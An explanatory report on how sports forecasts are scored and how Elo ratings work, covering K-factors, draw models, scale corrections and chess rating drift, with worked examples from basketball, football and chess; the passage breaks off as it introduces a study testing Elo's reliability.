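# Elo ratings as forecasts of match results, and how they compare with box-score statistics

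## What makes a match forecast good?

An Elo rating is a single number that represents the strength of a player or team. It rises after a win and falls after a loss, and the difference between two ratings gives a forecast of the next game between those opponents. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and others have since applied it to tennis, American football, basketball and football (meaning soccer throughout this report). The basic version uses only who played whom and who won.

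Basketball forecasts can also draw on the box score, a table of counts from each game such as shots, rebounds, turnovers and free throws. The analyst Dean Oliver reduced these counts to four ratios, the Four Factors, which describe how a team played rather than whether it won. Box-score statistics might forecast better than Elo because they contain more information about each game. When a team wins by a point on a lucky bounce, plain Elo counts that win like any other, while the box score may show that the other side played better. But Elo uses results, which are what we want to forecast, and it adjusts for the strength of each opponent, which a simple average of shooting figures does not. Only data can settle which advantage matters more, and that requires an agreed standard for comparing forecasts.

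### Picking winners

A forecaster can say that Boston will win tonight, or that Boston has a 64% chance of winning. The probability is more informative because it gives both the favored team and how likely that team is to win.

Accuracy is the share of games in which the predicted winner won. Bunker and Susnjak (2022), in *The Application of Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Match Results*, reviewed 31 papers on team sports and found it by far the most common measure. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how likely the forecaster thought each win was. A correct pick counts the same whether the side was given a 51% or a 99% chance of winning, and so does a wrong one. Two forecasters who pick the same winners all season therefore have the same accuracy, even if one is so overconfident that they would go broke betting on their own probabilities.

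An accuracy figure also means little without a baseline, the score a forecaster could get with almost no knowledge. *Features selection in NBA outcome prediction through Deep Learning* (Migliorati, 2021), the main study in this report's comparison of Elo and the Four Factors, found that home teams in the NBA, the North American professional basketball league, won 59.27% of regular-season games from 2004 to March 2020. Always picking the home team would therefore have been right 59% of the time, so a model with 67% accuracy is about eight percentage points better than this baseline, though seventeen better than a coin toss. The baseline also varies by season, and was 61.19% in 2012–13 but 55.10% in the shortened 2019–20 season.

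Accuracy has an upper limit. Even a forecaster who knows that a side's true chance of winning is 64% will pick the wrong winner 36 times in 100 on average. Equally skilled forecasters are less accurate in football, where a draw is a third possible result, so Bunker and Susnjak charted two-outcome and three-outcome studies separately.

### Scoring a probability

A score uses the whole forecast only if it depends on the probability itself. The Brier score and log loss both do, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If a side wins after a 64% forecast, the gap is 0.36 and its square is 0.13. Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual result, which for the same game is −ln(0.64), or 0.45. A 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25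 and a log loss of 0.69 whoever wins.

| Probability given to the side that won | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 64% | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 36% | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

The Brier score for a single game can never exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives a result zero probability and then sees it happen gets an infinite log loss.

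The Brier score and log loss are both proper, which means that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. If the true chance is 64%, a forecaster who says 64% will average a Brier score of 0.23 over many such games (0.64 × 0.13 plus 0.36 × 0.41), while one who says 90% will average 0.30. Both will have the same accuracy, because they pick the same side every time. Csurilla and Csató (2026), in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, therefore treat accuracy as descriptive only. In their 600 European matches, the model that picked the most results correctly, 57.7%, had a log loss of 0.928, while a blend of two models that picked only 56.8% had a better log loss, 0.923.

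A simple baseline for these scores is to give every NBA home team a 59.27% chance of winning. In a period when home teams won that often, this forecast gets a Brier score of 0.241 and a log loss of 0.676, barely better than the 0.25 and 0.693 of a coin toss. Most of the scale is out of reach, so arguments about sports forecasts are often about differences in the third decimal place.

Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If the home side wins around 70 of every 100 games in which a model gave it about a 70% chance, the model is well calibrated there. If it wins only 58, the model is overconfident. The usual check sorts forecasts into bins and makes this comparison in each. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who gives every home side 59.27%, the overall home win rate, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish good teams from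 bad ones.

AUC measures how well forecasts separate wins from losses. It is the chance that a randomly chosen game the home side won had a higher home forecast than a randomly chosen game it lost. Suppose the home side won three games, with forecasts of 80%, 60% and 55%, and lost two, with forecasts of 70% and 40%. The win had the higher forecast in four of the six possible pairs of a win and a loss, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving them all would make the probabilities wrong without changing the AUC.

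A model can be good at ranking teams by their chance of winning but poor at estimating the probabilities, or the reverse. *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025) recommends one type of neural network for ranking teams, because it had the better AUC, and another for contests that score the probabilities themselves. The probabilities matter a great deal for betting. In *Machine learning for sports betting*, Walsh and Joshi (2024) trained models on several NBA seasons and simulated bets on one more. Choosing models by calibration returned +34.69% on average, while choosing them by accuracy returned −35.17%. Because the bets covered only one season, the direction of that result deserves more trust than its size.

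### When a draw is possible

A football forecast needs three probabilities for each match, for a win, a draw and a loss. Log loss is calculated the same way as with two outcomes. The Brier score has three squared gaps between forecast and result. Some authors add these up and others, including Csurilla and Csató, average them, so 0.54 in one paper can be the same performance as 0.18 in another. Brier scores from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

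Some researchers also want the score to account for the order of the results, since a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. The ranked probability score does this by comparing running totals. If the home side won and the forecast was 60% home, 30% draw and 10% away, the forecast's running totals after the first two outcomes are 0.6 and 0.9, and the result's are 1 and 1. The squared gaps are 0.16 and 0.01, and their average is 0.085. Swapping the last two probabilities, to 10% draw and 30% away, changes the forecast's totals to 0.6 and 0.7 and worsens the score to 0.125. The Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, is 0.26 for both forecasts. The example comes from Constantinou and Fenton's *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting*, which argues that the first forecast is plainly better and should score better.

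Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disputes this. One result can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown. If an away win was more likely than a draw, the second forecast was better, whatever the result. Wheatcroft also compared the scores by simulation. He derived realistic probabilities from the betting odds of 39,343 matches, drew artificial results from them, and counted how often a forecaster with the true probabilities scored better than one who was slightly off. Log loss favored the true probabilities most often. When the two forecasters were very close, the Brier score came next and the ranked probability score last.

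In practice no forecaster is perfect, and two proper scores can rank a pair of flawed forecasts differently. Wheatcroft leaves that case open. The ranked probability score remains common in football research. The dispute over it doesn't arise in basketball, which has no draws, because with two outcomes the score reduces to the Brier score.

### A fair test

These scores are meaningful only if the model uses pre-game data, meaning information available before the game being forecast. A model given the shooting and rebounding figures from the game itself will score well, because a team that outshoots its opponent usually wins, but it is describing a game already played. Subtler leaks are easy to miss, such as a season average that includes games played after the one being forecast.

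A model must also be scored on games it hasn't seen. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training games and then fail on new ones, so researchers hold some games back, ideally later ones. Many machine-learning tools instead shuffle the data at random, which can let a model train on games from March and then predict games from January. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) treats implausibly good results as a warning sign of this mistake, and cites a decision-tree model with a reported accuracy of 99.56% in a field where most studies with three outcomes get 45% to 55%. The held-back games are also no longer really unseen if somebody tries a hundred versions of a model and reports whichever did best on them.

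Luck also affects a model's accuracy. The standard error of an accuracy figure, its typical chance variation, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy and n the number of games. For 67% accuracy on 4,500 games, about a quarter of the NBA games that Migliorati used, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. A model could easily score 66% on one such set and 68% on another with no change in skill. Migliorati lists earlier NBA studies with accuracies between 67% and 74.4% and finds the results very hard to compare. One of those studies used only 650 games, for which the standard error would be at least 1.7 points.

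Comparing two models on the same games is more precise, since an upset that both get wrong cancels out. If they pick different winners in a tenth of the 4,500 games, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is only about half a percentage point. Csurilla and Csató apply the same idea to probability scores by taking the difference between two models' scores for each match and estimating the uncertainty of the average difference.

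### Betting odds as a yardstick

A forecast is useful only if it beats the home-team baseline. Betting odds are the usual upper benchmark because they reflect injuries, line-ups and whatever else bettors know, but they first have to be converted into probabilities.

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet of 1 returns, including the stake. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.50 on the home side and 2.70 on the visitors. If the odds were fair, each side's probability of winning would be one divided by its odds, which gives 66.7% and 37.0%. Those add up to 103.7%, and the excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin. The simplest way to remove the margin is to divide both probabilities by 1.037, which gives 64.3% and 35.7%.

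Simple division assumes that the margin falls on both sides in proportion, and usually it doesn't. Bets on outsiders tend to be worse value than bets on favourites, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias, so simple division makes the outsider look a little too strong. Shin's method, which models a bookmaker guarding against bettors with inside knowledge, lowers the outsider's probability further and gives the home side in this example a 64.8% chance.

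The choice of method for converting odds to probabilities makes little difference. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, compared the methods on 90,014 football matches. With odds from the bookmaker Bet365, simple division had a log loss of 1.00372 and Shin's method 1.00336. A difference of 0.00036 can be statistically significant over that many matches, but it is far too small to change the conclusion about a rating system.

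A recent NBA benchmark needs no such correction. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses prices from Polymarket, an online exchange where people trade contracts that pay 1 if a team wins and 0 if it doesn't, so the price can be read as a probability. On 1,136 markets from the 2026 season, the average pre-game price was well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.2034 and a log loss of 0.5918. The AUC was 0.741 a day before tip-off and 0.753 an hour before. The home-team baseline had a Brier score of 0.241, so a rating or statistic would have to improve on it by about 0.04 to match the market. This comparison is rough because the baseline comes from earlier seasons.

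Jia and colleagues also tried to improve on the prices, with a model that used recent price moves and trading volume. They trained it on early 2025, chose the version that did best on late 2025, and froze it. Its simulated bets made a small profit on the late-2025 games, which could have been luck, and lost money in 2026.

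## How does an Elo rating change after a game?

Arpad Elo was a physics professor at Marquette University and a chess player of roughly master strength. In 1959 Jerry Spann, the president of the US Chess Federation, appointed him to overhaul the federation's ratings, which then followed a system designed by Kenneth Harkness. In its basic form, a player's new rating after a tournament was the average rating of the opponents, plus 10 points for every percentage point scored above 50%, or minus 10 for every point below. A player rated 2000 who won every game against a field averaging 1400 therefore dropped to 1900. Elo complained in Babcock's *1982 Badger Chess Interview with Arpad Elo* that somebody could score 100% and lose points. He also rejected the theory behind the system, which implied that a player's good, bad and average performances were all equally likely. He said players perform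 near their average more often than at the extremes.

The federation replaced its rating system with Elo's at its 1960 meeting in Saint Louis, according to the World Chess Hall of Fame. FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted Elo's system in 1970. Bobby Fischer topped its first list a year later with a rating of 2760, according to FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo*. Elo did all of FIDE's rating calculations himself on a desk calculator until 1980. He set out the theory in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978).

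### The two formulas

The first formula gives a player's expected score, the average result predicted for a game when a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. Every 400 points of rating advantage multiplies the ratio of the player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a player rated 400 points higher has an expected score of about 0.91 per game.

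The second formula updates the rating after the game:

new rating = R + K × (S − E)

R is the old rating, S is the actual score (1, 0.5 or 0) and K is the K-factor, which sets how many points one result can move the rating.

Suppose Anna has a rating of 1500 and Ben 1400, and K is 50. Anna's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. If she wins, she gains 50 × (1 − 0.64) = 18 points and Ben loses 18. If Ben wins, Anna loses 50 × 0.64 = 32 points and Ben gains 32. If they draw, Anna loses 7 points. If the ratings are right, these changes average out to zero, because a player who wins 64% of the time gains 18 points in 64 games out of 100 and loses 32 in the other 36.

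Suppose they play three games and Ben wins only the second.

| Game | Anna and Ben before | Anna's expected score | Winner | Anna and Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1500, 1400 | 0.64 | Anna | 1518, 1382 |
| 2 | 1518, 1382 | 0.69 | Ben | 1484, 1416 |
| 3 | 1484, 1416 | 0.60 | Anna | 1504, 1396 |

Ben's win in the second game earned him 34 points, not 32, because Anna's first win had widened the gap between their ratings. Later games affect the final ratings more because each update reduces the effect of earlier ones. If Ben's one win had come first, Anna would have finished on 1510, and if it had come last, on 1497.

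### Why the points add up

Anna's and Ben's ratings sum to 2900 throughout. Their expected scores add up to 1, and so do their actual scores, so if Anna scores 0.36 more than expected, Ben must score 0.36 less. With the same K for both, one player gains as many rating points as the other loses.

The formulas also use only the difference between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any expected score or update, so a rating of 1500 is meaningful only relative to others in the same pool. Elo told Babcock that he had kept Harkness's four-digit numbers only to avoid confusing players during the changeover.

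Chess federations break the conservation rule in several ways, mainly by giving players different K-factors. Under FIDE's rating regulations (2023), a 16-year-old rated 2200 has a K of 40, while an opponent rated 2400 has a K of 10. If the teenager wins, the teenager gains 30.4 points and the opponent loses only 7.6, so 22.8 new points enter the pool. If the opponent wins, 7.2 points disappear. These gains and losses cancel out on average if the ratings are accurate, but the pool grows if the teenager is better than the rating suggests, as improving juniors often are.

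The US chess federation deliberately adds points to its rating system. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, describe a bonus for players who do much better than expected in an event, and rating floors, which stop an established player from falling much more than 200 points below his or her peak. A player who once reached 1941 can never drop below 1700. When a player already at the floor loses, the winner gains points but the loser's rating doesn't fall.

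### Speed against noise

Under the Elo update rule, the K-factor determines how quickly a rating approaches a player's true strength and how much it fluctuates afterwards.

In the expected-score formula, 10^(−D/400) equals e^(−D/s), where D is the rating difference and s = 400/ln(10), or about 174. Near an even match, the expected score rises by 1/(4s) for each rating point. Suppose Anna's rating is 100 points too low and she plays opponents whose ratings are correct and close to hers. She will score about 100/(4 × 174) = 0.14 more per game than the formula predicts. With K = 20, her first game raises her rating by an average of 2.9 points, or 2.9% of the gap, and the next game closes 2.9% of what is left.

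The gap therefore shrinks exponentially, with a time constant of 4s/K games. For K = 20 this is about 35 games, after which 63% of the gap has gone on average. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, suggests waiting two or three time constants, or 70 to 104 games at K = 20, before treating a rating as settled. By then 86% to 95% of the gap has gone on average.

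The same updates also add noise to the rating. Even if Anna's rating is exactly right, a win or loss in an even game moves it up or down by K/2, or 10 points for K = 20. Each such game adds K²/4 to the variance of her rating, while the pull back toward her true strength removes a fraction K/(2s) of the existing variance. The two effects balance at a variance of sK/2. For K = 20, that is about 1,740, a standard deviation of about 42 points.

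| K | Games to close 63% of a gap | Standard deviation once settled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 29 |
| 20 | 35 | 42 |
| 40 | 17 | 59 |
| 60 | 12 | 72 |

Doubling K halves the waiting time but raises the standard deviation by only about 41%, because it grows with the square root of K. Szczecinski checked the formulas by running 200 simulations of 30 players whose strengths stayed fixed. With an average K of 20, the variance was 1,762, close to the predicted 1,740. With K = 60, it was 5,807, compared with a predicted 5,220, so the formula's prediction is somewhat low when K is large.

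This noise is large compared with the gaps between top players. Both players' ratings are noisy, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(Ks), or 59 points at K = 20. Szczecinski's rule of thumb is to call one player better only when the gap is at least that big. This is right about 84% of the time. At K = 10, which FIDE uses for its top players, the threshold is 42 points. Draws reduce the noise, so the threshold falls to about 30 points if half the games are draws. But in March 2026, players ranked next to each other in FIDE's top 20 were all less than 20 points apart.

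*Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that, as K shrinks toward zero, the long-run distribution of the ratings narrows around the true strengths. This holds only if those strengths don't change. With K = 1, the time constant is about 700 games, or more than eight 82-game regular seasons for an NBA team, so the team's best players would have left long before its rating caught up with them.

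### How federations set K

Because a newcomer's rating is mostly a guess, federations start with a large K and then reduce it. FIDE uses a K of 40 for a player's first 30 games, and for anyone under 18 with a rating below 2300. It then uses 20 until the player reaches 2400, and 10 from then on, even if the rating later falls.

FIDE also updates ratings once a month instead of after every game. It works out each game's expected score from the published ratings, adds up the differences between actual and expected scores, and multiplies the total by K. The order of results within a month therefore makes no difference. A rating could move too far in a month with many games, because it isn't corrected between them. FIDE limits this by lowering K when K times the number of games would exceed 700, so a player with a K of 20 who plays 40 games in a month gets a K of 17.

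ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reported that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, won 11 games out of 11 in weak tournaments in 2025 and gained 0.8 points for each. FIDE at the time counted any rating gap of more than 400 points as 400, so his expected score was 0.92 and each win added 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points. FIDE has since dropped this limit for players rated 2650 or more. If such a player beats someone rated more than 735 points lower, the expected score rounds to 1 and the win adds no points.

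US Chess used to give each player a K-factor of 32, 24 or 16, depending on their rating. It now uses K = 800/(N′ + m), where m is the number of games in the event and N′ is the effective number of earlier games, a measure of how much the old rating can be trusted. For a four-game event, K is 80 for a player with N′ = 6 and 14.8 for a player with N′ = 50.

The 800 comes from treating the new rating as a weighted average, in which the old rating counts as N′ games of evidence and the event as m games. This K would produce exactly that average if the expected score rose in a straight line from 0 at 400 points behind to 1 at 400 points ahead, and it comes close with the curved formula. N′ is capped at 50, and the cap is lower for weaker players (20 for someone rated 1700). Without a cap, K would keep shrinking as a player played more games, and a veteran's rating would hardly move.

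### Choosing K by forecasting

Federations set K partly by convention, and they consider fairness and players' patience as well as forecasting. Anyone who only wants good forecasts can try several values and keep the one that predicts best. The ratings before a game don't depend on its result, so every game can serve as a test.

Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, tested four sets of K-factors on 4.6 million online games of Ludo, a dice-based board game. In three of the sets, K fell as a player gained experience, and they tried several rules for when it should drop. For each combination, they computed everyone's ratings and predicted the winners from the rating gaps. They then compared the F1 scores, which measure how well the predicted wins match the actual ones, with 1 being perfect.

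The scores ranged only from 0.548 to 0.554, so the choice barely mattered. A constant K of 30 was at the bottom of that range. Several settings were practically tied for best, and one of them was picked at random.

K can matter more than the Ludo result suggests. Ludo involves a lot of luck, and the average player in the data had played only about 29 games, so many ratings were still settling. The F1 score, like accuracy, ignores the probabilities, and K often changes the size of a rating gap without changing who is ahead. Log loss is more sensitive to K. In Szczecinski's simulation, raising K from 20 to 60 worsened log loss from 0.59 to 0.62, but the simulated players had fixed strengths, which favors a small K. For real teams, the best value depends on how quickly their strength changes and has to be estimated from their own results.

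### The statistics behind the update

The update rule is a standard statistical procedure applied one game at a time. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, in which each competitor has a fixed positive strength and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. If we define strength as 10^(R/400), this is the expected-score formula. Anna's strength at 1500 is 1.78 times Ben's at 1400, so her expected score is 1.78/2.78, or 0.64.

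The usual way to estimate the strengths is maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed results most probable. The logarithm of that probability, called the log-likelihood, is easier to work with. Suppose P is the model's probability that Anna beats Ben. After one game, the log-likelihood is ln(P) if she won and ln(1 − P) if she lost.

Gradient ascent improves an estimate by moving it a little in the direction in which the log-likelihood rises, by an amount proportional to the slope. The logistic curve has a convenient property here: when Anna's rating rises by one point, P rises by P(1 − P)/s. Dividing this by P gives the slope of ln(P), which is (1 − P)/s. The slope of ln(1 − P) is −P/s. With S = 1 for a win and S = 0 for a loss, both cases fit one expression:

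slope = (S − P)/s

If we change Anna's rating in proportion to this slope, the change is K(S − P), where K is a constant. This is the Elo update. The slope for Ben's rating is the same size with the opposite sign, so his rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Log loss is the negative of this log-likelihood, averaged over games, so every Elo update lowers the log loss on the game just played. K sets the step size. Anna's first win raised her expected score against Ben from 0.64 to 0.69, so the log loss for that result would fall from 0.45 to 0.38. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) explains this connection and describes Elo as a learning algorithm for the Bradley–Terry model.

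Instead of updating ratings after each game, one can fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once. Anna won two games out of three, so the best-fitting strengths are in the ratio 2 to 1, a gap of 120 rating points, whatever the order of the games. The Elo gap started at 100 and ended at 95, 108 or 119, depending on when Ben won. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers both methods as ways to rank AI models, recommends the full fit when the whole history is available. That makes sense for competitors whose strength doesn't change, but for a basketball team, the full fit gives a game from three years ago the same weight as last night's, while Elo gives older games less and less weight.

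### Elo's own curve

This derivation works only for the logistic curve. With another curve G, the slope has an extra factor, G′/(G(1 − G)), where G′ is the steepness of the curve at that point. The factor drops out only if it is constant, and *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (Holý and Černý, 2026) gives a short proof that it is constant only for the logistic curve.

Elo himself modeled a player's performance in a game as a random value from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 points, so the difference between two players' performances has a standard deviation of about 283. A player's expected score is the probability that they outperform their opponent. Later users switched from the normal curve to the logistic curve because it is easier to calculate. Statisticians pointed out only afterwards that the logistic curve makes the update an exact gradient step.

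With the normal curve, Elo's update differs slightly from the true gradient, which includes an extra factor. That factor is about 27% larger at a gap of 400 points than in an even game, so a strict gradient step would react more to a big upset than Elo's rule does. Szczecinski doesn't consider this critical in practice, since updating one game at a time is an approximation anyway. The normal and logistic curves also give similar predictions. For a 400-point gap, the logistic curve, which US Chess uses for established players, gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91. FIDE's table, which is still based on Elo's normal curve, gives 0.92.

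## How does a rating gap become a win probability, and is the probability right?

The expected-score formula gives the higher-rated side 0.64 for a gap of 100 rating points and 0.76 for a gap of 200. In a sport without draws, such as basketball, these numbers are win probabilities, because a team scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Where draws are possible, the expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, so the same expected score can correspond to different win probabilities. An expected score of 0.6 could mean 60% wins and 40% losses, or 40% wins, 40% draws and 20% losses.

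An Elo update depends only on the difference between the actual and expected scores, so a player who draws two games instead of winning one and losing the other ends up with almost the same rating. A forecaster who wants separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss therefore has to add a model of draws.

### Draws

Chess players draw more often when they are strong and evenly matched. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, analysed 3.9 million tournament games from 2015 to 2023. Before the Covid pandemic, players drew about 27% of games when both were rated 1700 and about 40% when both were rated 2300. When White was rated 2400 and Black 2200, they drew about 26%.

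An ordered model adds a random amount of luck to the rating gap. White wins if the total is above an upper threshold, Black wins if it is below a lower one, and anything in between is a draw. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, fitted these thresholds to 7.7 million FIDE-rated games. When the two players' ratings average 2000, White wins if the total is above +96 and Black wins if it is below −150. White's threshold is closer to zero because moving first is an advantage. The distance between the thresholds grows from 195 points at an average rating of 1800 to 348 points at 2400, so stronger players draw more often.

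Milvang's formulas give these probabilities for two games in which White's rating is 200 points higher:

| White and Black | White wins | Draw | Black wins | White's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 and 1700 | 68% | 20% | 12% | 0.78 |
| 2500 and 2300 | 60% | 33% | 7% | 0.76 |

White's expected score is close to Elo's 0.76 in both games, but the draw is much more likely between the stronger players.

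Szczecinski uses an adjacent-category model instead. It gives each result a weight, and the probability of a result is its weight divided by the total of the three. A loss has weight 1, a draw has weight cx and a win has weight x², where x grows with the rating gap and equals 1 in an even match. The constant c sets how common draws are. The chance of a draw in an even match is c/(c + 2), which is a third if c is 1 and a half if c is 2.

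When a draw counts as half a win, the Elo update is an exact gradient step for this model only if c is 2. A team with an expected score of 0.64 would then win 41% of its games, draw 46% and lose 13%, which is far too many draws for football. Szczecinski fitted the model to international matches and estimated c at about 0.74, which makes 27% of even matches draws. Elo can rate teams sensibly without a realistic draw rate, but forecasting results requires one.

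### Why favorites score less than the formula predicts

The formula also makes favorites look too strong. The statistician Jeff Sonas compared FIDE's expected scores with the results of 1.54 million chess games played between October 2007 and August 2010 (*The Elo rating system*, 2011). Players with a 180-point advantage scored about 70% when the formula gave 73%, and those with a 240-point advantage scored about 76% when it gave 80%. The standard error of the 240-point score is less than one percentage point, because it comes from 3,180 games. Favorites scored below the formula over most of the range, but they scored above it at very large gaps. FIDE capped the expected score at 92%, while favorites 700 to 900 points ahead scored 98% or more.

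When Sonas removed the cap and multiplied every gap by 5/6, which is equivalent to raising the scale from 400 to 480, the formula matched the results closely. Szczecinski cites the same finding as a scale about 1.25 times the official one, or 500. For a 200-point gap, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/480)) = 0.723 with a scale of 480 and 0.715 with 500, compared with 0.76 at the official scale.

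Noise is one reason a rating gap overstates the difference in true strength. Luck moves ratings up and down, so the players at the top of a list tend to have been lucky lately. Suppose the true strengths in a group have a variance of 15,000 (a standard deviation of 122 points) and noise adds a variance of 1,740, as it does at K = 20. Noise then makes up about 10% of the variance in the ratings, and two players whose ratings differ by 200 points differ in true strength by only about 179 points on average.

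Uncertainty about the true gap lowers the favorite's chances a little more, because the expected-score curve flattens as the gap grows. If the true gap is equally likely to be 80 or 280 points, the favorite's expected score is the average of 0.61 and 0.83, which is 0.72, compared with 0.74 if the gap is certain to be 180 points.

Szczecinski combines the two effects into one correction, which multiplies the scale by

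a × √(1 + 2v / (a × (1.6s)²)), where a = 1 + v/V

Here v is the variance of the noise, V is the variance of the true strengths, and s is again about 174 for chess. The 1.6 converts between the logistic and normal curves. In his simulation of 30 players, the formula gave a correction of 1.10 at K = 20 and 1.40 at K = 60. Fitting the scale directly to the simulated results gave 1.13 and 1.45. The correction left the log loss at 0.59 for K = 20 but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.60 for K = 60.

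Noise probably explains only a small part of what Sonas found. FIDE's largest K-factor at the time was 25, and ratings in Ben-Moshe and Genesove's chess data have a standard deviation of about 266 points, so real differences between players are large compared with the noise. With these values the correction is about 1.06, not 1.2. The formula also assumes that ratings have settled around fixed strengths, which isn't true when improving newcomers keep joining the pool.

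Noise matters more over a short season. In *Assessing the Convergence of the Elo Ranking Model*, Robbins simulated 30 teams playing 82 games each, as in an NBA regular season, with results that followed the Elo formula exactly. After 20 to 30 games, the correlation between the ratings and the true strengths was above 0.9, so the teams were in nearly the right order. But the win probabilities were still off by 10% to 20% on average at the end of the season. Real forecasters do better because they start with ratings from earlier seasons, while Robbins started every team on the same rating.

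### One model for rating, another for forecasting

Szczecinski advises leaving the Elo update alone and fitting a separate forecasting model to the ratings it produces. The forecaster first runs Elo through the past games and records the rating gap before each one. The forecaster then treats those gaps as fixed data, finds the scale, home advantage and draw frequency that best predict the results, and tests the fitted model on later games. Putting the new scale back into the Elo update would be pointless, because it would only stretch all the ratings.

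He tried this on 5,719 men's international football matches from June 2018 to July 2024, using the ratings that FIFA, football's world governing body, calculates with a version of Elo. He fitted the forecasting models to matches from November 2020 to November 2022 and scored them on later matches. All the models used the same ratings.

| Forecasting model | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Elo's implied model, with draws in half of all even matches | 0.998 |
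| Draw frequency from past results | 0.904 |
| Draw frequency and home advantage from past results | 0.894 |
| Draw frequency, home advantage and scale all fitted together | 0.891 |

A forecast that gives each of the three results a probability of one third has a log loss of 1.099. Most of the improvement came from using a realistic draw frequency and the accompanying change of scale. Szczecinski calls the model in the top row a straw man, though he notes that one of his earlier papers used it.

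He also tested whether a better rating method would help, using simulated games with draws and K = 20. The implied model had a log loss of 1.118. Plain Elo ratings with a fitted forecasting model got 0.987, and ratings from a method that used the correct draw rate and home advantage got 0.984. A forecaster who knew the true strengths would have got 0.976. In this test, changing the forecasting model reduced log loss far more than changing the rating method did.

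The FIFA ratings were still too close together, which is the opposite of the problem noise causes. The scale that forecast best was about 30% smaller than the one Szczecinski's formula gives for settled ratings without noise, so the forecasting model had to enlarge the gaps between ratings. A rating takes two or three time constants of matches to settle, and by 2020 no national team had played even one. By 2024, 80% of teams had played less than one and 98% less than two. Weak teams rarely reach the important matches, which have a large K, and many of their games are friendlies with a K of 5 or 10. At a K of 10, one time constant on FIFA's scale is about 104 matches.

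Elo forecasts can therefore be too cautious as well as too confident. Fitting the scale to results can correct both errors, but the noise formula applies only to ratings that have settled.

### Drift in chess ratings

A fitted scale can go out of date. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) found that chess players with a 200-point advantage had scored only 68% over the previous five years. Elo's formula needs a scale of about 610 to produce that score, compared with 480 for the games from 2007 to 2010. A forecaster still using 480 would have predicted a score of 72%.

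Sonas blames the way FIDE calculated first ratings. Between 2010 and 2013, some newcomers started too low and took points from established players, while others started too high and lost points to them, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Later, far more newcomers started too low, most often between 1000 and 1199. They won more than their ratings implied, which left the players they beat underrated too, and those players then took points from others. This spread the lower ratings too far apart. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against opponents rated near 1400, while the formula predicted 8%. Between 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60% as large as differences in rating.

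FIDE responded in March 2024 by raising every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so a player on 1000 moved to 1400 and one on 1500 moved to 1700. FIDE also began adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to a newcomer's first results, which pulls extreme first ratings toward the middle. Sonas simulated the games of 2022 and 2023 as if FIDE had compressed the ratings in January 2022, and estimated that this would have removed about two-thirds of the favorites' shortfall. The rest remained mainly because ratings above 2000 didn't change. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, the chess blogger vladchess (2025) argued that ratings above 2000 were still deflating a year later.

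Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that draw rates have also changed, rising from about 24% of games before March 2020 to about 28% after August 2021, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. The increase was about the same among pairs of players who had met with the same colors in both periods. They suggest that players prepared better after September 2020, when a much stronger version of the free chess program Stockfish came out, although they couldn't observe who used it. If all players improve by the same amount, the gaps between them stay the same and their ratings don't change. A draw model fitted to games from 2019 would have underestimated draws in 2022 by about four percentage points.

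### Is one number enough?

Rescaling changes how much a rating gap counts, but still describes each competitor with a single number. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that this number never changes. Holý and Černý point out that true win probabilities need not depend on ratings in this way, and that game results can test whether they do.

In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) ran such a test on eight sets of results, from chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, the board game Renju, the video game StarCraft, the digital card game Hearthstone, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two language models' answers.

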